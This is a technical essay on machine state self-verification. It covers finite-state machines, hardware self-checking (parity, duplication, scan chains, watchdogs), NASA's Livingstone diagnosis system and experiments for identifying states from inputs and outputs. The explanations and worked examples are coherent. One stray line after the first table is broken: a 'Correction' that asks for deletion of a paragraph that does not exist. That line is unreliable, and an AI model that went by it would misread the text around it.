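# Can a Machine Check Which Internal State It Is In?

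## What a machine's state is, and three things a self-check can mean

State self-verification means having a computing machine report correctly on its own internal condition. Desktop computers do a simple form of this when they test their memory at start-up, as do disk drives when they count their own read errors. Work in several fields bears on how far such checks can go. Results in automata theory, the mathematics of abstract machines, limit what anyone can learn about a machine's state, and hardware engineers have methods for testing circuits. Philosophers have asked whether a machine's report on itself could amount to self-knowledge, and researchers have recently run experiments on the same question with language models.

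The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *Minds and Machines* (1960) that the puzzles of the mind–body problem arise for "any computing system capable of answering questions about its own structure", and so have nothing to do with whatever may be special about human experience. One of his examples was the question of how a Turing machine, an abstract computer with a finite list of states and an unlimited tape, ascertains that it is in state A.

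### States, inputs and the transition table

A finite-state machine is a device with a fixed, finite set of states. It takes inputs one at a time and produces outputs. Each input moves it to a next state, which may be the same as its current one. The state is everything about the machine at a given moment that, together with the next input, determines what it does next. Earlier events affect what the machine does only through their effect on its present state.

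Computation Structures' *Finite State Machines*, a lecture for beginners, illustrates that last point with an electronic combination lock. The user enters 0s and 1s on a single input wire, and the lock opens whenever the last four entries were 0, 1, 1, 0. The lock only has to track how much of the combination the latest entries make up (nothing, 0, 01, 011, or all of it), so five states are enough. Storing all of the last four entries would take four bits and would keep details of wrong entries that the lock doesn't need. If the user enters a 1 right after the lock opens, the lock moves to the 01 state instead of starting over, because the last two entries, 0 and 1, could be the start of a second correct attempt.

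A transition table lists the machine's next state for each pair of state and input. Each pair needs exactly one entry, because a missing or second entry would leave the next state undetermined.

Hardware usually stores the state in flip-flops, circuits that each hold one bit. In most designs, a clock signal makes them all update together. A machine with *n* flip-flops has up to 2^*n* states, so as *n* grows, there are soon too many to check one by one.

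In 1956, Edward F. Moore described a machine that has four states and accepts a 0 or a 1 as input. Its output depends only on its present state and continues until the next input arrives. *A Uniform Approach to Test Computational Complementarity* (Calude, Mills and Mills, 2004) gives the transitions and outputs below. The column of stored bits is added to show one way to store the four states in two flip-flops.

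| State | Stored bits | Output | Next state on input 0 | Next state on input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 01 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

This section follows the machine's run.

*(Correction: please delete the paragraph just above, which begins "Calude and his co-authors". It is a drafting slip and not part of the section, which continues here.)*

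Suppose the machine starts in state 1 and receives the inputs 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. It passes through states 1, 4, 2, 1, 3, 4, 2, 1, 3, 4 and emits 0100010001. It emits ten outputs for nine inputs because the starting state also has an output.

The circuit behind the table is small. Call the two stored bits *a* and *b* and the input *x*. Three formulas then produce every entry:

- next *a* = (NOT *b*) OR (NOT *a* AND *x*)
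- next *b* = *a* OR (NOT *b* AND NOT *x*)
- output = *a* AND *b*

In state 2, for instance, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. On input 1 the first formula gives 1 and the second gives 0, so the flip-flops change to 10, which is state 3.

### Physical state and logical state

A component condition is the status of one part, such as whether a flip-flop is on or off, or whether a gate works or has failed. The physical state of a machine is all of its component conditions taken together. Its logical state is the row of the transition table that the machine is in.

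Several physical states can realise one logical state. Moore's machine could have a third flip-flop that copies the latest input for a repair technician and feeds nothing else in the circuit. The three flip-flops would have eight patterns, but the table would still have four rows. Patterns 110 and 111 would both count as state 4, since both make the machine emit 1 and go to state 2 whatever the next input is.

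Some physical states realise no logical state. The combination lock needs three flip-flops for its five states, which leaves three of the eight patterns unused. *Computation Structures* points out that if the lock somehow landed in one of these, it would be in a state missing from its own diagram, and suggests a circuit that sends every unused pattern back to the initial state. Moore's machine, built with two flip-flops, has no unused patterns. An accidental bit flip in it always produces another legitimate state, so a search for impossible patterns would never catch the error.

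The same table can also run on different hardware. With two flip-flops, there are 24 ways to assign the four patterns to the four states, and a builder could use relays instead. *Functionalism, computationalism, and mental states* (Piccinini, 2004) quotes Putnam's contrast between "the engineer's structural blueprint" and the logician's machine table, two descriptions of one device. In *Robots* (1964), Putnam applies the contrast to robots that say "it looks red" whenever flip-flop 72 is on. A robot can use the sentence correctly without knowing that it contains flip-flops. To assert "flip-flop 72 is on" with good reason, it would need a theory of its own construction and some observations. Other robots might realise the same condition in different parts and still use the sentence "I have the sensation of red" in the same sense.

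So "I am in state 4" and "both my flip-flops are on" are different reports, even in a machine where they are always true together. The code links them, and someone has to settle it beforehand. A later argument of Putnam's, which David Chalmers discusses in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, shows why. Suppose a system passes through seven different physical states in a row. If we define A as "the first, third, fifth or seventh of these" and B as "any of the others", the system has gone through the sequence ABABABA, as a machine that alternates between two states would. A monitor that could group physical states this freely after the event could never give a wrong answer, so its reports would be worthless.

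A table can also have more rows than the machine's behaviour requires. Computation Structures describes a robotic ant that follows the wall of a maze. The first version has five states, two of which have the same outputs and, for each input, the same next state. Merging these two saves a flip-flop. Before the merger, a monitor wired to the flip-flops could have reported which of the two states the ant was in, but an observer of its movements could not. Moore's machine has no such duplicates, because for any two of its states, some input sequence produces different outputs.

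### Three different checks

People use "self-verification" for at least three tasks, and a machine can succeed at one while it fails another.

*Naming the present state* means giving the row of the table that the machine is in now. For Moore's machine, the answer is one of four states. Someone with access to the flip-flops can read the state directly. Calude and Calude (2002), in *Automata*, describe it as visible if the machine is "screwed open". Moore was interested in what an experimenter can infer with the case shut.

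*Testing the parts* means finding out whether each flip-flop, gate and wire works. The result lists the condition of each part and doesn't have to include the machine's present state.

*Confirming the table* means establishing that every state behaves as specified. In Moore's machine, this means checking eight transitions and four outputs. The machine is in only one state at a time, so a single reading, however accurate, cannot confirm the whole table.

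A design error shows how the third task differs from the other two. Suppose the designer forgets the second half of the first formula, so that next *a* is just NOT *b*. This changes one of the eight table entries: in state 2, input 1 now leads to state 1 instead of state 3. Every gate still works as a gate of its type should, so the parts pass. A monitor that reads both flip-flops still identifies the state correctly, even when the machine is in state 1 and should be in state 3. Only the table is wrong, and the error is easy to miss. The nine-input run above visits all four states but uses only five of the eight transitions. It never applies input 1 in state 2, so the faulty machine still produces the right ten outputs.

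The circuit can also be correct while the monitor has a mistake in the list that turns bit patterns into state names. If someone has swapped the entries for 01 and 10, the monitor outputs "state 3" in state 2 and "state 2" in state 3. All the parts work and all eight transitions are right, but the machine misreports its state half the time if it spends equal time in each of the four states. A technician who tested the monitor only in states 1 and 4 would find nothing wrong with it.

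If the technician's extra flip-flop sticks at 0, only the parts test fails. A component has broken, but nothing else in the circuit depends on it, so the machine still follows its table and a monitor on the other two flip-flops still identifies every state correctly. Whether the fault matters depends on what the part was for. If it was a backup, the fault does no harm until the machine needs it.

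A stuck flip-flop in the main circuit is more awkward. Suppose the flip-flop that stores *a* is stuck at 0. From state 1, input 0 should produce the pattern 11, but the flip-flops end up at 01. Another 0 takes them to 00, and an input of 1 leads to 00 from either pattern. The machine never outputs a 1 again. Throughout, the monitor reads the flip-flops accurately and outputs "state 2" for 01 and "state 1" for 00, as the code requires.

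The report "state 2" is true according to the code. But a state is also supposed to determine what the machine does next, and in the table, input 1 takes state 2 to state 3, while this machine goes to state 1. The pattern 01 with a working flip-flop and the pattern 01 with a stuck one are different physical states, and only the first behaves as state 2 should. The two readings of the question give different answers only when something has broken or the design is wrong, which is also when people most want an answer. A monitor that reads only the stored bits gives the same output whether the flip-flop is working or stuck, so anyone who uses its report to predict the machine's next step is also relying on the circuit to follow its table.

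## Building an internal monitor and matching its readings to states

A monitor that only copies a machine's stored bits cannot show that a flip-flop is stuck. It also needs a separate source of information about what the bits should be. Engineers can supply this information in several ways, which differ in the resources they require and the faults they miss.

Ordinary computer systems already track some of their own states. Amir, Anderson and Chaudhri's *Report on DARPA Workshop on Self-Aware Computer Systems* gives battery level and free memory as examples. It calls this self-monitoring and distinguishes it from explicit self-awareness, in which a system has a model of itself that its general reasoning can use. Self-monitoring requires no reasoning, and a circuit of a few gates can do it.

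In *Self-Test and Diagnosis for Self-Aware Systems*, Kochte and Wunderlich (2017) distinguish self-checking from self-testing. A self-checking circuit looks for errors while the machine does its normal work. A self-test applies chosen inputs and compares the responses with the correct ones, and it often has to interrupt the machine's normal work.

### Parity bits and duplicate circuits

*Which Concurrent Error Detection Scheme to Choose?* by Mitra and McCluskey describes the plan that most self-checking circuits follow. One circuit computes the output, a second uses the same inputs to predict some feature of that output, and a checker compares the prediction with the actual output.

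A common choice of feature is parity, which is 0 if the number of 1s is even and 1 if it is odd. Moore's machine stores 00, 01, 10 and 11 in its flip-flops *a* and *b* for states 1 to 4. A third flip-flop, *p*, can hold the predicted parity of the next state, computed from the present bits and the input *x*:

- next *p* = (*a* AND *b*) OR (NOT *a* AND *x*)

After each step, the checker compares *p* with the actual parity of *a* and *b*. Suppose *a* is stuck at 0. From state 1, input 0 should lead to 11, so *p* becomes 0. But the flip-flops hold 01, which has odd parity, and the checker raises an alarm at once.

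A parity check misses any error that flips two bits, and one fault can do that if two formulas share a gate. Both formulas for Moore's machine use NOT *b*, so a designer might save a part by using one inverter for both. If the inverter's output sticks at 1 while the machine is in state 2, an input of 0 sends the machine to 11 instead of 00. Both patterns have even parity, so the checker raises no alarm. The alarm comes one step later, when the machine stays at 11 instead of moving to 01. With separate inverters, one stuck inverter would have changed only one bit, and the checker would have raised the alarm immediately.

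Designers who rely on a single parity bit therefore don't let the outputs share gates, which adds gates and takes up more area. Mitra and McCluskey compared areas for eight small test circuits. The parity version was smaller than a full duplicate in five, by at most 11%, and larger in three, in one case by half. Parity saves more area in registers, where one extra bit replaces a second register.

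Duplicate-and-compare uses two copies of the whole circuit and raises an alarm when their outputs differ. It catches any fault in one copy as soon as the fault changes an output, but it misses mistakes that both copies share. For example, if a designer leaves half a formula out of Moore's machine, a second machine built from the same drawing goes to the same wrong state.

Mitra and McCluskey measured this weakness by simulation. For each fault in a circuit, they searched for the second fault that would hide the largest share of the wrong outputs. With identical copies, the same fault at the same place in the other copy always hid all of them. When the two copies computed the same function with different gates, the checker still caught between 30% and 70% of wrong outputs on average, depending on the circuit. For parity, the range was 6% to 53%. These figures are for the worst pairs they could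 find, so most double faults would be easier to catch.

Kochte and Wunderlich put the extra area for duplication at about 120% of the original logic. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Microarchitectural Hardware Fault Detection for Application-Specific Requirements*, Papadopoulos, Giannoula and colleagues (2025) estimated that duplicating a whole processor core takes 100% more area and 43% more power but doesn't slow programs down. Running every instruction twice on one core takes about 6% more area and 15% more power, but programs take roughly one and a half times as long. They also injected short-lived bit errors into the registers of the simulated processor. The duplicated core detected about 35% of these errors, and almost all the others had no effect on the program's result.

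### Checkers that show their own faults

An alarm wire stuck at "no error" gives the same reading as the alarm wire of a working machine. *General Design Rules for the Construction of … Self-Checking Checkers* (Smith and Metze, 1975) builds on a thesis by D. A. Anderson that defines what a circuit needs for its own faults to be detectable. The definitions assume a code (a set of valid patterns) and a stated list of faults.

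- A circuit is *self-testing* if, for every fault on the list, at least one valid input makes it produce an invalid output.
- A circuit is *fault-secure* if, under every fault on the list, no valid input makes it produce a valid but wrong output.

A circuit with both properties is totally self-checking. Any fault on the list can show up in normal use, and the outputs are correct until it does.

A checker can do this with two output wires instead of one. The patterns 01 and 10 mean "no error", and 00 and 11 mean "error". In the parity checker for Moore's machine, the first wire can carry the parity of *a* and *b*, and the second the opposite of *p*. States 1 and 4 then give 01, and states 2 and 3 give 10. If the first wire sticks at 0, states 1 and 4 still give 01, but states 2 and 3 give 00. A fault in either wire shows up in two of the four states, so it goes unnoticed until the machine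 reaches one of them. Here that takes only a few steps, because every path through the table keeps returning to state 4 and then state 2.

Smith and Metze designed checkers for codes in which every valid pattern has the same number of 1s. Moore's machine could use four flip-flops, with exactly one on in each state. If several flip-flops fail towards the same value, the number of 1s changes and the checker detects the error, whereas a parity check misses any even number of changes. This takes two more flip-flops than the machine needs.

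The guarantee covers only the listed faults, and it assumes that the checker exposes each fault before a different one occurs. Kochte and Wunderlich also recommend periodic self-tests so that hidden faults don't accumulate in the circuit and its checker.

### Scan chains and watchdog timers

Parity and duplication can reveal an error without identifying the machine's state. A scan chain gives access to every flip-flop. *Scan design techniques* describes the usual construction, which puts a two-way switch in front of each flip-flop and controls all the switches with one signal. In normal mode, each flip-flop takes its next value from the logic. In test mode, each takes the value of the flip-flop before it, so the bits move along the chain and out at the end, one per clock tick.

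Suppose Moore's machine is in state 3, with 10 in its flip-flops, and the chain runs from *a* to *b* to an output pin. The pin shows 0, then 1 after one tick. If the tester feeds in 0s during the reading, the flip-flops hold 00 after the second tick, so the machine is in state 1 and the original state is lost. To restore it, the tester can instead feed each bit that comes out back into the start of the chain.

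*Easily Testable Sequential Machines with Extra Inputs* (Fujiwara, Nagao and colleagues, 1975) shows how to extend any finite-state machine in this way by adding two input symbols, one that shifts in a 0 and one that shifts in a 1. For a machine with *n* states, reading the state then takes log₂ *n* steps, rounded up, and putting the machine into any chosen state takes at most that many.

Because the chain can load a state, a tester can also use it to check the transition table. If half of the first formula is missing, Moore's machine goes from state 2 to state 1 on input 1, instead of to state 3. To detect this, a tester can load 01, run the machine normally for one tick with input 1, and shift out the result, which will be 00 instead of the 10 that the table requires.

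A scan chain misses whatever happens between readings, and the machine has to stop its normal work for each one. The chain itself can also break. If the link from *a* to *b* sticks at 0, the tester reads *b* correctly and then gets a 0 for *a*, whatever *a* holds. Pushing a known pattern through the chain first would expose this. In an example from lecture notes from Rohini College of Engineering and Technology, a chip has 100,000 gates and 2,000 flip-flops, and scan adds 6.7% in gates and two gate delays to each signal path. Reading all 2,000 flip-flops through a single chain takes 2,000 ticks. Kochte and Wunderlich add that shifting makes many gates switch at once, which can draw more power than is available in normal use.

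A watchdog timer checks much less and needs very little hardware. It is a counter that raises an alarm or restarts the machine unless some expected event resets it in time. Moore's machine outputs a 1 at least once in any four consecutive steps, so a watchdog could count 0s and raise an alarm at the fourth in a row. That would catch flip-flop *a* sticking at 0, after which the machine never outputs a 1. It would miss the design error in state 2, because the faulty machine still produces its 1s on time. A watchdog that resets on every clock tick would miss both faults, because it only checks that the clock is running.

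### The reading table

Once a monitor has its readings, someone has to work out which states they go with. A reading table lists what the monitor reads in each state. For Moore's machine with a parity bit, the full table is short:

| State | First flip-flop (*a*) | Second flip-flop (*b*) | Parity (*p*) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
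| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A designer can work out which readings match each state from the circuit diagram. A technician without the diagram has to put the machine into each state and record the readings, which requires another way of knowing the state. That might be a scan chain, or a known starting state together with a transition table that the technician already trusts.

Suppose the technician monitors only the second flip-flop and wants to detect state 4. The inputs 1 and then 0 take the machine from state 1 to state 3 and then to state 4. The second flip-flop is off in states 1 and 3 and on in state 4, so the technician proposes the rule that the machine is in state 4 if and only if this flip-flop is on. The rule fails at the next step, because either input takes the machine to state 2, where the second flip-flop is also on.

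Under the rule, the flip-flop is on whenever the machine is in state 4 and off in every other state. Visits to state 4 can support only the first claim. Supporting the second requires checking the flip-flop in each of the other states, and the technician had left one out.

More visits to states 1, 3 and 4 would not have helped. A reading that is on or off in each of four states has 16 possible columns in the table. Observing it in three states leaves two columns, which differ only in the entry for state 2. In general, observing a reading in *k* of *m* states leaves 2^(*m*−*k*) possible columns. A circuit diagram can rule some of these out.

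A better rule for state 4 is that both flip-flops are on. The machine's output follows the same rule, so one reading of the output distinguishes state 4 from the rest but puts states 1, 2 and 3 into a single state class. Reading only the second flip-flop gives the classes {1, 3} and {2, 4}.

The monitor can identify every state only if each one gives a different combination of readings. Since *k* binary readings have at most 2^*k* combinations, distinguishing *m* states takes at least log₂ *m* readings. Four states need two readings. The combination lock has five states, so it needs three, because two readings give only four combinations and at least two states would share one. The readings can all come from one wire at different steps, as in the shift register of Fujiwara and colleagues, which meets the limit exactly.

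A monitor can have enough readings and still fail to distinguish every state. The first flip-flop and the output give two binary readings, enough to label four states, but both are 0 in states 1 and 2. The second flip-flop and the parity bit distinguish all four.

The monitor needs more readings if it must also report whether the flip-flops work. Each flip-flop can be working or stuck, and can hold 0 or 1, which makes four conditions. Two flip-flops have 16 combinations, which take at least four binary readings to tell apart. The stored values provide only two of those four, so the other two must come from elsewhere, such as attempts to change each bit.

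### When a flip-flop or a monitor line is stuck

A wire in the monitor can stick, as a flip-flop can, and both faults may produce the same first wrong report. The table below compares three versions of Moore's machine, each starting in state 1 and receiving three 0s. In the second, the monitor's line from *b* is stuck at 0 but the flip-flop works. In the third, flip-flop *b* is stuck at 0.

| Version | States the monitor reports | Machine's outputs |
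|---|---|---|
| No fault | 1, 4, 2, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Monitor's line from *b* stuck at 0 | 1, 3, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Flip-flop *b* stuck at 0 | 1, 3, 3, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The second report is "state 3" with either fault. If the line is faulty, the machine follows its table correctly but the reports are wrong. If the flip-flop is faulty, the monitor reads the stored bits accurately but the machine no longer follows its table.

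That report conflicts with the transition table, in which input 0 takes state 1 to state 4. A monitor that compared each report with the table would detect the fault but could not locate it. The output would reveal the location, because at the same step the machine with the bad line emits a 1 and the machine with the bad flip-flop emits a 0. This assumes that the output gate has its own connection to the flip-flop. If the gate took its value from the monitor's line, a single stuck wire would corrupt both the report and the output, and comparing them would be useless.

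### How much an alarm is worth

When faults are rare, most of the alarms from even a good monitor can be false. Suppose 1 machine in 1,000 is faulty, and a monitor detects 99% of faulty machines but also gives a false alarm on 1% of healthy ones. Among 100,000 machines, 100 are faulty, and 99 of those set off the alarm. So do 999 of the 99,900 healthy machines. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are correct.

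If *r* is the share of machines with a fault, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is right is

*dr* / (*dr* + *f*(1 − *r*)).

Raising the detection rate to 100% leaves the share of alarms that come from faulty machines at about 9%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% raises that share to about 50%. Silence is far more reliable than an alarm in this example, since only 1 of the 98,902 machines without an alarm is faulty.

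A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first's. With the same rates, two alarms in a row are right about 91% of the time. Repeating a test whose sensor is stuck adds nothing, because whatever caused the first false alarm will also cause the second. In the procedure Kochte and Wunderlich describe, when a self-checking circuit raises an alarm, the system runs a separate test of the suspected part before deciding how to respond.

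An alarm can correctly report an error in a component and still be unhelpful. In one design that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested, small extra cores repeat the main core's work in segments and compare all the registers at the end of each segment. This design detected 52% of the injected errors, compared with about 35% for the duplicated core, partly because it also caught wrong values that the program would have overwritten without using. Papadopoulos and colleagues count these detections as false positives, since a system that corrects every detected error would waste time on them.

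### Livingstone: inferring the state of a spacecraft

Nobody could write out a table matching a spacecraft's readings to its states, so NASA researchers built Livingstone, a program that works out the likely state from a model. *A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems* (Williams and Nayak, 1996) describes the program. The model lists each component's modes, including ways it can fail. A valve driver, for example, can be on, off, resettable or failed. The model also gives the expected behaviour in each mode and the probability of each change of mode.

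Williams and Nayak tested it on a simulated spacecraft based on Cassini, the Saturn probe. The model had 80 components with an average of 3.5 modes each. That gives about 3 × 10^43 configurations (3.5^80), though the actual total is somewhat smaller because the number of modes varies between components. Telling 3 × 10^43 configurations apart would take at least 145 binary readings, but designers limit the number of sensors because each one adds weight.

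At each step, Livingstone uses the commands the craft has received, the sensor readings and the configurations it rated as likely a moment earlier. It starts with the most likely explanation, normally that every component did what it should, and checks whether the model's predictions contradict the readings. If they do, it identifies a set of assumptions that cannot all be true, which Williams and Nayak call a conflict. It then skips every explanation that contains the conflict and moves to the next most likely, so it doesn't have to check every configuration.

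Suppose the craft has opened the valves to an engine, but the accelerometer shows no thrust. This conflicts with the assumption that the valves, the engine and the accelerometer are all working. The program can therefore discard any explanation that leaves all three intact, such as one that blames only a camera switch, without checking it. A failed engine and a failed accelerometer would each explain the reading, so both stay on the list, ranked by probability. If accelerometers fail more often than engines, the program checks the failed accelerometer first. As in the false-alarm calculation, the ranking takes into account how rare each fault is.

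In seven simulated failures, Livingstone checked between 4 and 16 candidates and took 1.5 to 5.5 seconds on a workstation of the period. Six failures left two possible explanations and the seventh left three, because the sensors could not distinguish between them. Williams and Nayak also tested Livingstone on ten standard circuits, the largest with 3,512 components, and it checked between 18 and 140 candidates. It stopped after finding ten explanations, or when the next was 100 times less likely than the best. Stopping early keeps the search fast, but it can leave the true fault off the list if that fault is rare enough.

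Livingstone flew in May 1999 on Deep Space One, a NASA probe for testing new technology. It was part of Remote Agent, a system that also had a planner and an executive, the program that carried out the plans. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that the team had tested Livingstone's part of the system on the ground in hundreds of likely failure situations. The failures planned for the flight were also simulated, but the software could not distinguish them from real ones.

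The first run began on 17 May. Remote Agent coped with a camera switch that appeared to be stuck on, and made a new plan that left the camera running. The next morning, the controllers saw that it had not ordered the ion engine to stop thrusting when it should have. Two processes in the executive were each waiting for the other. The fault depended on tiny differences in timing, and had not appeared in thousands of chances on the ground. Other telemetry from Remote Agent looked healthy. Livingstone did not detect the fault because its job was to infer the state of the spacecraft, and the fault was in the executive. The controllers stopped the run with about 70% of the test objectives met.

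The team wrote and tested a six-hour replacement overnight, and it ran on 21 May with three more simulated failures. JPL, which ran the mission, reported in *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* that the software revived an electronics unit by reactivating it. The software also recognised that a sensor had failed rather than the device it was measuring, which is the same distinction as between a stuck monitor line and a stuck flip-flop. The third failure was a thruster stuck off.

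An unplanned problem arose in the same run. Some supporting software failed to confirm that the ion engine had changed state, and Remote Agent correctly stopped the start-up sequence. Nayak and colleagues report that this left Remote Agent's record of the spacecraft's state inconsistent with the actual state. The mismatch was harmless, and the run met its remaining objectives.

NASA later tried a more powerful version of Livingstone on simulated faults aboard its Earth Observing-1 satellite, according to the news article *Artificial Intelligence May Aid Space Mission Technical Glitches*. *Simulation-Based Verification of Livingstone Applications* (Lindsey and Pecheur, 2003) describes a tool that tests Livingstone's diagnoses by searching through simulated situations.

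## Finding the state from inputs and outputs when it cannot be read

Livingstone had sensors throughout the spacecraft. Someone testing a sealed machine sees only its inputs and outputs, but can often work out its state from them if they have the transition table.

The tester works by elimination, starting with every state as a candidate. After applying an input, the tester looks up the output and next state for each candidate. The tester rules out the candidates whose output differs from the real one, replaces each remaining candidate with its next state, and applies another input.

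A *homing sequence* is a series of inputs whose outputs always reveal which state the machine is in at the end. A *distinguishing sequence* reveals which state it was in at the start, because each starting state produces a different series of outputs. Every distinguishing sequence is also a homing sequence, since a tester who knows the starting state can use the machine's transition table to work out the final one. Working back from the final state to the starting state may be impossible, because different starting states can lead to the same final state.

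### Moore's machine with the case shut

The table below shows the outputs a tester sees when giving one input to Moore's four-state machine. The first output in each pair comes from the starting state, before the input arrives.

| Starting state | Outputs with input 0 | State afterwards | Outputs with input 1 | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 4 | 0, 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 3 |
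| 3 | 0, 1 | 4 | 0, 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 1, 0 | 2 | 1, 0 | 2 |

A single input of 0 is a homing sequence. Outputs of 0, 0 mean the machine is now in state 1, outputs of 0, 1 mean state 4, and outputs of 1, 0 mean state 2. A single input of 1 works too, so the tester can watch one step of the machine's normal work without choosing the input.

The starting state is harder to find. Any two states can be told apart. A 0 separates state 2 from states 1 and 3, a 1 separates state 3 from states 1 and 2, and only state 4 outputs a 1 before any input. But the tester has only one copy of the machine and must choose which input to try first. A 0 sends states 1 and 3 to state 4 with the same outputs, so no later input can show which of the two the machine started in. A 1 likewise sends states 1 and 2 to state 3 with the same outputs. Turker, Hierons and colleagues call an input like this a merging input in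 *Efficient state identification for finite state machine-based testing* (2025).

Moore used this machine to prove that a machine can have four distinguishable states and still have no experiment that always identifies the one it started in. An input of 0 will reveal the starting state if it was state 2, and an input of 1 will reveal it if it was state 3, but no experiment can establish that the machine started in state 1.

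Two copies of the machine in the same starting state would solve the problem. The tester could give a 0 to one and a 1 to the other, and each row of the table would produce a different pair of results. A characterizing set is a set of input sequences that includes, for every pair of states, one that tells them apart. According to Lee and Yannakakis's survey *Conformance Testing*, every machine with *n* distinguishable states has a characterizing set of at most *n* − 1 sequences, each at most *n* − 1 inputs long. With only one machine, the tester would have to return it to its starting state before trying the second sequence, but doesn't know which state that was.

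Calude and Calude compare this with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, because answering one question about the machine's past makes another unanswerable. The comparison is limited, since Moore's machine was in a definite state, whereas in quantum mechanics assuming a definite hidden state leads to a contradiction.

They also describe a milder version of the problem, in which state 3 outputs the 1 instead of state 4. The tester can then pick any one state and find out whether the machine started in it. The inputs 0, 1 test for state 1, the inputs 0, 0, 1 test for state 2, and a single 1 tests for state 4. State 3 needs no input. But each of these input sequences merges two of the other states, so the tester has to guess which state to test for, and a wrong guess can make it impossible to find the starting state.

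A *synchronizing sequence* takes the machine to the same final state from every starting state. For Moore's machine, the shortest ones have six inputs. One of them, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, always ends in state 3. The tester then knows the current state without seeing any output, but can't infer the starting state from it. If the starting state matters, as when a technician wants to know what a device was doing when it failed, someone has to read or copy it before the test.

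### Preset and adaptive experiments

In a preset experiment, the tester fixes all the inputs in advance, while in an adaptive one, each input can depend on the outputs so far. Adapting doesn't help with Moore's machine, because states 1, 2 and 3 all output 0 before the first input, so the tester has nothing to adapt to.

In other cases, it can save time. *FSM Sequences* (Mařík, 2023) describes a machine with four states and two inputs, *a* and *b*. The machine produces an output with each transition, so it outputs nothing before the first input.

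| Starting state | On *a*: next state, output | On *b*: next state, output | Outputs for *a*, *a*, *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C, 1 | D, 1 | 1, 2, 2 |
| B | A, 1 | C, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| C | D, 2 | B, 1 | 2, 2, 1 |
| D | C, 2 | A, 2 | 2, 2, 2 |

The last column has four different entries, so *a*, *a*, *b* is a preset distinguishing sequence. No preset sequence of two inputs can distinguish all four states, but an adaptive tester needs only two inputs. If the first input, *a*, produces a 1, the starting state was A or B, and a second *a* separates them. If it produces a 2, the starting state was C or D, and a *b* separates them.

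### How long the experiments take

Finding the current state of a machine with *n* distinguishable states takes at most *n*(*n* − 1)/2 inputs. We can see why by grouping the states according to their responses to all sequences of up to *k* inputs. If one increase in *k* splits no group, no later increase will, so each increase must split at least one group until every state is on its own. There are therefore at least *k* + 1 groups, until the number of groups reaches *n*.

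Suppose *m* candidates remain. If they were all in one group, there could be at most *n* − *m* + 1 groups. Sequences of up to *n* − *m* + 1 inputs divide the states into more groups than that, so at least one of these sequences separates two of the candidates, and applying it rules out at least one candidate. Going from *n* candidates to one therefore takes at most 1 + 2 + … + (*n* − 1) = *n*(*n* − 1)/2 inputs.

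For Moore's machine the bound is six, although one input is enough. A machine with 20 flip-flops can have 1,048,576 states, which gives a bound of about 5.5 × 10^11 inputs. At a billion inputs a second, that many would take about nine minutes. With 40 flip-flops, reaching the bound would take about 19 million years, while a scan chain would read all 40 in 40 ticks. Most machines need far fewer inputs than the bound, but a tester can't assume that without studying the table.

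The bound assumes that every state has a defined response to every input. *The effect of partiality and adaptivity on the complexity of FSM state identification problems* (Yenigun, Yevtushenko and colleagues, 2018) covers machines in which some responses are missing. The tester then has to avoid any input that is undefined for one of the remaining candidate states, and a homing sequence may not exist. Deciding whether one exists is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that can be solved with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. All known general methods for such problems can take exponential time.

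A machine with a complete table and distinguishable states always has a homing sequence, but it may have no distinguishing sequence. *Testing finite-state machines* (Lee and Yannakakis, 1994) showed that an adaptive distinguishing sequence is much easier to find than a preset one. The paper gave a method that can decide in polynomial time whether an adaptive sequence exists, so the time grows only as a fixed power of the machine's size. If one exists, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 inputs are enough, the same as the homing bound. For preset sequences, the decision is PSPACE-complete, and the shortest sequence can be exponentially long.

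The advantage of adapting depends on the machine being predictable. If the same input can have several results, as in a device with random or unmodelled behaviour, deciding whether an adaptive test exists becomes harder than deciding whether a preset one does. Alur, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis proved in *Distinguishing Tests for Nondeterministic and Probabilistic Machines* that the adaptive problem is EXPTIME-complete, so every general method takes exponential time on some machines. The preset problem remains PSPACE-complete.

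When no sequence separates all the states, a tester can look for one that separates most of them. In Moore's machine, the single input 0 separates three of the four states, such as 1, 2 and 4. Finding the largest set of states that a sequence can separate is again PSPACE-complete in general, this time even for adaptive sequences, according to *Incomplete Distinguishing Sequences for Finite State Machines*.

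States are easier to tell apart in real systems than these worst cases suggest. In *State Identification for Labeled Transition Systems with Inputs and Outputs*, van den Bos and Vaandrager (2020) built adaptive tests for five academic and industrial case studies, using models in which a state may have more than one possible output. Usually no test could separate all the states, but the tests they built separated at least 99% of the pairs that any test could. The remaining pairs can still matter if they include the one someone needs to tell apart.

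### Confirming the table from outside

Elimination relies on the table matching the machine. Suppose the machine has the design error in which input 1 leads from state 2 to state 1 instead of state 3. If it starts in state 2 and receives a 1, it outputs 0, 0. A tester using the table for the correct machine concludes that it is in state 3 when it is in state 1, and nothing in the experiment reveals the mistake.

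To test the table itself, engineers use a *checking sequence*. This is a series of inputs to which every incorrect machine, within certain limits, gives at least one incorrect output. Lee and Yannakakis set out the usual limits in their survey:

- The specified machine can get from any state to any other.
- It has no two equivalent states, meaning states that give the same outputs for every series of inputs.
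- The machine under test accepts the same inputs and doesn't change during the test.
- It has no more states than the specified one.

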